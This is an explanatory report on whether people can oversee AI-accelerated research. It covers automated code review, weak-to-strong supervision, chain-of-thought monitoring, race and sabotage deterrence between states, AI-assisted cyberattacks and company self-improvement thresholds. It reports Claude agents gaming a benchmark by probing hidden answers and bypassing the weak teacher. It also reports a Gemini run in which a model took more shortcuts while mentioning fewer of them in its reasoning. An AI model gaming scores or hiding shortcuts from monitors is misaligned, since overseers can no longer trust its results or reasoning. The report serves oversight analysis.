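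The audits are better suited to catching mistakes that a well-informed person would have noticed. The cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems had internet access because of a misunderstanding between two companies. An auditor who asked to see how the test network was sealed off might well have found the error before the models broke into anything.

### Using AI to review AI's work

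AI can help check research as well as write it, so people may not have to keep up unaided. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. The company ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, before they reached users.

Anthropic's checks at the time missed those bugs, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the test included only missed bugs, so it doesn't show whether the automated reviewer would also catch the ones that human reviewers find, and it can't justify replacing people. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code that another copy of Claude wrote, because both could make the same wrong assumption.

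The volume of code also matters. Suppose a company produces eight times as much code and the number of such bugs grows in proportion. If the automated reviewer removes a third of them, users will still encounter 5.3 times as many as before. The reviewer would have to catch seven out of every eight bugs to keep that number from rising.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Agents might also work out better ways for people to supervise AI. This was the subject of the experiment in which a team of Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the set-up. A weak model teaches a stronger one, in the way that people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

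(result with the weak teacher − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result).

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

The two researchers scored 0.23 by tuning four existing methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, shared results on a forum and scored 0.97 in five days. They worked perhaps seven times as many hours as the researchers, but at $22 an hour they were much cheaper.

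The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. All these results came from two small models. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

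The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence against the 0.97 method than it first appears. The researchers suspect that they applied the 0.78 method badly, and they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

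The agents cheated too. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and stopped using the weak teacher. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. Agents could also submit unlimited attempts, which let them tune their methods to the test and may account for part of the 0.97.

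Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people can keep up with AI's help. But Anthropic chose the experiment's problem because it has a clear numerical score, which most safety research lacks. Anthropic also warns that future agents may produce an "alien science" that people can't verify.

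### Reading a model's reasoning

People can also check a model by reading the steps it writes before it answers, which sometimes reveals a shortcut that is hard to see in the finished work. But as in the Mythos 5 case, a monitor that accepts what a model writes as true can be misled, and training can make the reasoning less informative.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used related terms, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share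 of shortcuts it took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the later 126. They would also have seen much less talk of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model had improved.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The penalty on reasoning fairly clearly caused the effect, because the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about level in a similar run without the penalty. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

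Some evidence suggests that models' written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found that frontier models have little ability to control their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things deliberately. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini models have more of this ability than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had at release because the test did not exist yet. Google's accident shows that training can remove mentions of shortcuts whether or not a model can hide them on purpose. A company that reads reasoning should therefore also look for shortcuts in the finished work and track how many of them appear in the reasoning.

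### How much code people can check

A rough calculation shows how soon human reviewers can no longer keep up. Suppose one person other than the author reads each change, so on average people must read as many lines as they submit. Assume a quarter has 60 working days and a person can read 200 lines an hour carefully enough to find a serious fault. The reading speed is a guess, and halving it would double the hours needed.

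The first two rows of the table use the open-source figures. The third starts from the open-source starting point and applies the eightfold growth in code that Anthropic reported, and the last adds one more doubling.

| Code output | Lines per person per day | Share checked with 1 hour of reading a day | Share checked with 2 hours | Hours a day needed to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 104 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
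| Mid-2026 | 295 | 68% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 8 times early 2024 | 835 | 24% | 48% | 4.2 |
| 16 times early 2024 | 1,669 | 12% | 24% | 8.3 |

At eight times the early 2024 output, people could still check everything if they spent half the working day on it. After another doubling, checking would take the whole day. The table overstates the checking time if much of the code is padding or comes from automatic tools, since nobody needs to read those lines closely. But it understates the time needed to keep two people familiar with the code. In early 2024, programmers mostly wrote their own code, so after a review two people knew it. If an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who knows it, and having two people read everything would double the hours.

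One remedy is to have AI sort the changes by risk and people read only the riskiest quarter. At eight times the output, that would take about an hour a day, but it works only if the AI rarely passes a dangerous change as safe. People can test this by reading a random sample of the changes it has passed. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed changes have one, provided they don't overlook any themselves. At 640 lines per change, the sample would take 960 hours to read. A hundred people reading for an hour a day each could finish in two working weeks, but they would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the sorting model.

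## Judging the security consequences for states and industries

Better oversight inside an AI company does little to reassure people outside it. A government watching a rival's AI improve has to guess how capable that AI is, and a hospital has to defend its computers against attackers whose tools may be newer than its last security review. Conflict between states over AI is still mostly a forecast, but companies and public bodies are already dealing with AI-assisted attacks.

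### How fast progress could start a race

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States in AI. The significance of that lead depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every four months, the leader's AI can do tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's. If they doubled every two months, it could do tasks eight times as long. The gap in capability could therefore widen even if China stayed six months behind.

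A government that is behind in AI may fear that it will never catch up. It could cut safety checks to go faster, steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races could lose, set off a war, or help bring about AI that nobody controls.

Poor assessment of AI capabilities makes war more likely. Governments can count a rival's aircraft and missiles but not its AI capabilities, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of those capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its systems.

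The fear also depends on how much the winner would gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a state's ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. To gain this advantage over a nuclear power, a state would need to limit the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. It might have to find nearly all the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Wildeford and Delaney add that the trailing country could steal the leader's model.

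These are good reasons to doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. But the belief that it would is dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government that holds it may be tempted to attack early.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium, and finds that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under some conditions. A much simpler example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10, while each side loses 100 in a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. If both states stop, neither gains or loses. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

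| Chance of catastrophe if one state races | Chance if both race | Best choice if the rival stops | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Race (4.5 against 0) | Race (−10 against −14.5) |
| 15% | 20% | Stop (0 against −6.5) | Race (−20 against −23.5) |
| 15% | 30% | Stop (0 against −6.5) | Stop (−23.5 against −30) |

With the lowest risks, both states race, although both would do better if both stopped. With risks of 15% and 20%, each would stop if it could be sure the other had stopped too, so a reliable way to check would be very valuable. With risks of 15% and 30%, each does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

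The size of the prize also matters. If winning were worth 30 and losing were worth -30, both states would race at risks of 15% and 20%. A government therefore needs reasonable estimates of both the danger and the prize, which current risk assessments are too weak to supply.

Some politicians already talk as if winning at AI would bring enormous gains. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from ambitious safety proposals for fear of falling behind. However, Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American efforts to win could start such a race.

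### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for stopping such a race relies on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

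For this to keep the peace, several conditions have to hold:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI.
- They can disable it, and it stays vulnerable to them.
- Each side knows roughly what would provoke the other and how the other would respond.
- The damage stays limited, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built away from cities.

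Wildeford and Delaney doubt most of this. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a state could keep advancing without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a suitable red line is the point where a large number of AIs do AI research with full autonomy. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

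To deter a bid for superintelligence, rival states have to detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to watch, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built at much lower cost than leading American models, partly through better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. A state that watched only chips could miss such a breakthrough. It could also see a bid for superintelligence in a large chip order that was meant for a national cloud computing service.

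Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only estimate Anthropic's acceleration within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, and the company's staff would be trying to keep it out. Closer spying might help, but AI Frontiers notes that it could also be used to steal secrets and catch up, so the target might treat it as hostile.

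Speed is a further problem, because rivals might have no time to respond if automated research produced superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect the process to take months to years. They also suggest setting earlier red lines if the first one proves too late. But earlier lines are closer to what companies already do, which makes it harder to justify attacking anyone for crossing them.

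Rivals would also need to know that sabotage would work. According to Wildeford and Delaney, a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier development is still easy to disrupt, because it needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and because the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Their argument is stronger for disrupting the training of a very large model than for stopping research, since a strike on one site would leave copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge intact elsewhere.

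Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise an objection about incentives. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged, so why not try? In symbols, if sabotage succeeds with probability s, success is worth V, and being sabotaged costs an extra K beyond the loss of the project, then trying is worthwhile when

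(1 − s)V > sK.

If a state loses nothing when its project is sabotaged (K = 0), it should try to build superintelligence unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If it values superintelligence at 100 (V = 100) and sabotage works 80% of the time, K must exceed 25 to deter it. K isn't zero, because wasted data centres are expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Whether this is enough to deter a state depends on how much it values superintelligence, and states that expect to dominate the world will set V very high.

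Sabotage could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the danger could grow over time, because rivals could threaten only missile strikes if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly. Better cybersecurity, which is good for nearly everyone else, would therefore make this form of deterrence more dangerous.

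Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that many of these problems would arise in any race for superintelligence. States would be tempted to sabotage each other even if no one had named the practice, and agreed warnings and inspections could make the sabotage less chaotic. This seems a good reason to talk to rivals early, but a weaker reason to expect stability, since deterrence would work worst when progress was fast and hard to see.

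Other researchers at RAND would rather make states less vulnerable to a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In July 2026 RAND also suggested that a country or company that lost the sprint to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it withstood disruption better. A state can start building resilience alone and benefit even if the forecasts of superintelligence are wrong, but resilience offers much less protection if people lose control of AI.

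### Poorly understood AI in military decisions

A race also encourages armed forces to use AI before they know how it will behave. Each side expects the other to react faster with AI, which pressures commanders to hand over decisions they would otherwise make themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues count this among the ways people could gradually lose control.

Nuclear weapons are the most worrying case. Several governments have promised that people will stay in control of them, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. A weaker state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find such a system attractive.

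Keeping a person in charge may not help much if that person relies on AI to learn what is happening. Suppose an AI system examines ten ambiguous events a day, such as odd radar returns or network failures, and wrongly reports one in a thousand as an attack. It would raise three or four false alarms a year. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand, assessors would need about 3,000 realistic tests with no false alarms. Too few real nuclear crises have occurred to provide these tests, so assessors would have to use simulations, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

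An adversary might also feed the system misleading information. Some judgements are also hard to specify in advance. Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that an AI programmed to treat both sides as rational actors might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

AI could make some crises safer. It may be less prone to fear and wishful thinking than people are, and it could help states monitor arms control agreements. Rendall and colleagues accept these possibilities. The benefits seem more plausible when people have days to check the AI's findings than when they have minutes to decide on a launch.

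### Finding, exploiting and patching software flaws

The most immediate problem for industries is flawed software. Nearly all large programs contain flaws, and some let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the developer, who writes a correction called a patch. They could instead write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Users remain vulnerable to the flaw until they install the patch.

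AI can speed up each of these steps, but by different amounts. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. The figure is the company's own and counts flaws found, so it doesn't show how many would have been easy for attackers to use. Even if only a tenth were useful to attackers, more than a thousand would need urgent repair.

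If developers fixed 500 flaws a week, ten thousand would take 20 weeks, and further searching would keep adding more. Whether people end up safer depends on how soon attackers get a model that can find the same flaws. A year would give defenders time to spare, but after two months more than half of the flaws would still be unfixed.

Publishing a patch creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. Suppose attackers take 10 days to turn a patch into an exploit, and a typical user takes 30 days to install it. The user is exposed for 20 days. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. The user could cut that to nine days by installing the patch in 10.

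Many organisations can't patch software quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure may leave it unpatched for years, for instance because the system has to run without interruption or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A bank can usually update its website overnight, but a water company may have to wait for planned maintenance. For such operators, isolating old machines from the internet may do more good than finding another flaw in them.

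### The attacks of autumn 2026

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported on 24 November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many. The number of reports may also differ from the number of separate attacks, since one flaw in a widely used product can lead to breaches at many organisations.

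On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. Attackers can target a power company without breaching its systems, so the warning is better evidence of what they are trying to do than of the damage they have done.

The British agency's account also contains the best evidence against alarm. The attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An organisation doesn't need to wait for a new kind of defence if it installs patches promptly, requires more than a password to log in and limits what each account can do.

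Still, an increase in attacks matters even if the methods are old. If good practice stops 98 of every 100 attacks, two get through, and if attackers make eight times as many attempts with the same success rate, 16 do. An organisation with poor security is in much more trouble, because cheap automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that were once too small to bother with. The agency could also describe only the attacks that somebody had noticed, so its account may omit the most skilful ones.

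### Forecasts of more capable attacks

Officials and companies had predicted a rise in AI-powered cyberattacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned, "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies told boards to make sure their defences would work during a real incident, because controls on paper were not enough.

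In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting that people would use AI for more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported the letter in the same week that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its own models from breaking into Hugging Face.

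Attacks have increased, as predicted. The British account gives much less support to the prediction that they would also become more complicated, at least up to late November. More complicated attacks may still come, because the models that attackers can get cheaply are weaker than the best ones. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities in that area at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

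Limits like these give defenders a head start. The signatories of the August letter called this period "the defenders' window" and argued that AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. They have an interest in saying so because they sell the tools, but Project Glasswing supports the claim that AI can find serious flaws in large numbers. The same ability would help attackers, so defenders gain more than attackers only if they get the tools first and can act on what they find.

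### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Developers can patch a faulty program within days, but replacing the cryptography that protects the internet takes years. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, though nobody has proved that a quick solution is impossible. Governments have been preparing to replace some cryptographic methods because a large quantum computer could break them. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematical problems, and the US standards agency NIST has published the main standards for them.

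In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

The news in December was more serious, and it reached the public in a confusing order. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the week:

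- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.
- On Wednesday 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call. In a separate statement that day, US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
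- On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet.

In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the attack announced on Monday. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

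The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Withholding these details is reasonable because a detailed description could help someone build an attack. But outsiders need the dates to tell how long the companies and the government took to understand the problem and warn others, and they need to know which algorithms are affected to judge its severity for themselves. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity, while the price of Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

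Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they responded to the findings at once by bringing the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to be done sooner. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA also told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. Those systems already faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's rules.

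There is reason to hurry even without an immediate threat, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. Suppose medical records have to stay secret for ten years and a hospital needs three years to change its encryption. Records it sends just before the change have to stay secret until 13 years from now, and a practical attack before then would expose some records that should still be secret. Finishing the change in six months would shorten that period to ten and a half years and leave far fewer records at risk, but it would not protect those already copied.

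This is only partly a case of a capability arriving before its assessment. The companies found the weaknesses by testing models before release, and they had time to warn the government. The steps that had to follow lagged behind. Experts needed to check the findings, officials had to decide whom to tell, and organisations had planned around the arrival of quantum computers. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, so a third could do the same and tell nobody. The joint statement notes that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

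Checking such results can take scarce experts a long time. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about the July findings, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES attack only made a very long calculation somewhat shorter, so nobody could confirm it by running it. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a person still has to check that it proves the right statement.

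The attack announced on Monday complicates matters because it targets the kind of cryptography that organisations are now hurrying to adopt. The attack is not practical, but in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve. He concludes that organisations should prepare to replace any algorithm quickly (crypto-agility). A company that takes two years to install a new algorithm everywhere, and would need another two to replace it, is still unprepared for a successful attack on that algorithm.

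### What sector supervisors lack

The regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies know their industries well, but their rules often assume that technology changes slowly. American bank regulators, for example, have long published guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or treat customers badly because it relied on a faulty model. Good practice under this guidance includes documenting models fully, recording serious problems once a model is in use and making sure they are fixed.

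In their 2026 revision of the guidance, the regulators described generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance", as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for checking a statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default, but not for an AI agent that reads applications, contacts customers and changes records.

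Despite the omission, banks still have general duties to manage their risks. The omission is understandable, because guidance written for the agents of early 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn. But examiners have no common standard for judging whether a bank's controls are good enough, and two banks could handle the same agent quite differently without either knowing what its supervisor expects.

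Certificates only partly fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors for the standard check whether a company has the right management processes, but don't test whether staff understand their systems. Nuclear regulators do test reactor operators, but reactors follow well-understood physical principles, and nobody can yet write an equally complete exam for operators of a frontier model.

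Supervisors also depend on what AI companies and governments choose to tell them. A bank supervisor who read the joint statement of 5 December would know that banks should move to post-quantum cryptography sooner, but not which of the banks' current systems were weakest. Without waiting for new guidance, supervisors could ask each bank for a list of its AI agents and what they may do without approval, the time it takes to install an urgent patch, and a tested plan for replacing an encryption algorithm.

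## Setting the point at which a limit applies

A rule that makes an AI company add safeguards or stop work needs a definite starting point, unlike a bank supervisor's request for a list of AI agents, which can be made at any time. If the rule applies too late, the dangerous model will already be helping to build its successor, but if it applies too early, companies will fight it or stop taking it seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written thresholds for AI that improves AI, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its own.

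### What a threshold needs

A usable threshold has four parts:

- a quantity that people can measure;
- a measurer who can see the evidence and gains nothing from a particular answer;
- a margin for error, so that the rule applies before the danger arrives;
- a consequence that everyone knows in advance.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for commitments that if a danger signal reaches one level, the company's protections must reach another, and that the company will pause if they can't. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could have scored much higher by copying their peers, since combining the best practice of each would have earned 54%.

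No company scored 25% or higher on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" about steps as serious as a pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what they would do. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Safety margins have been especially hard to set. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the scale of the models it had tested and the scale at which models might become dangerous. In October 2024 the company replaced this with informal estimates because it couldn't predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. That reason fairly reflected the state of the science, but the change left the policy without a number that outsiders could check.

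### What to measure

Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers keep getting more out of the same compute. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a model trained three years from now with compute just under a fixed threshold will be equivalent to one trained today with about 16 times as much. A compute threshold would also not have detected the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR was confident did not come from faster growth in training compute.

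Test scores are closer to what people worry about. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Starting from the 16 hours that METR reported for Mythos Preview in April 2026, models would reach that around September 2027 if horizons doubled every four months, or late in 2028 if they doubled every seven. They could reach it sooner, because 16 hours was a minimum. METR's tests can't measure time horizons anywhere near 330 hours, so a model could cross this line without anyone being able to show it.

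The share of research that AI does depends heavily on what one counts. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code and "leads" 26% of its research and development. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Agents therefore accounted for 76% of all workdays. A limit that applied once AI did half the research would cover OpenAI if measured by workdays, but not Anthropic if measured by the share of research and development that Claude leads, even if the two companies worked in the same way.

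The rate of progress is the most direct measure of whether AI is improving faster than its risks can be assessed. However, it can be measured only after the research is done, and only against a baseline. Both problems affect the companies' own rules.

### The companies' thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The framework's example is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, completed in just four weeks.

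OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. For AI self-improvement, this leaves a wide gap between a good assistant for each researcher and a fivefold acceleration. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has not defined a generation, explained how to compare progress across releases, or specified how many months count as "several". The rule could also apply very late, since three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could say that the acceleration had lasted.

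Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, also has two routes. On one, its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
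- That rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. If better methods and more compute normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubled progress would improve them 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double progress.

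In 2024, Anthropic used a different baseline, the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The company put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubled progress meant about a thousandfold a year. Anthropic's present ninefold figure is only an illustration, but a company that went from ninefold to 81-fold a year would meet the present rule's speed requirement while progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average (6.3 doublings a year against 5.1).

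Anthropic has kept revising the rule. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that its models had reached the threshold then in force had come to require judgements "more subjective than we would like". A new version that month defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, since it could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, and an April revision ruled out that meaning. The July version added that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In that version Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

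### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a filing for its share sale, which it amended twice in about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had already missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
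| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The company based its decision on its forecasts for future models and its "overall rate of progress" rather than the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment is compatible with the decision because it concerned a single model rather than the direction of the company's research.

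The word "expect" gives the rule a margin for error, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for test scores to confirm an acceleration. With a best estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would need to expect only a further 5% increase to reach a doubling.

But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and doesn't give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them. A company could also avoid this kind of threshold by forecasting slower progress. Anthropic instead forecast an acceleration, though in a document meant to warn investors about risks, where companies have legal reasons not to understate them.

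Informed people disagreed even about past progress. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the line, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by 15 July. The different dates may explain part of the disagreement.

The decision's practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, that duty may not yet apply. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

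### Lines based on human approval

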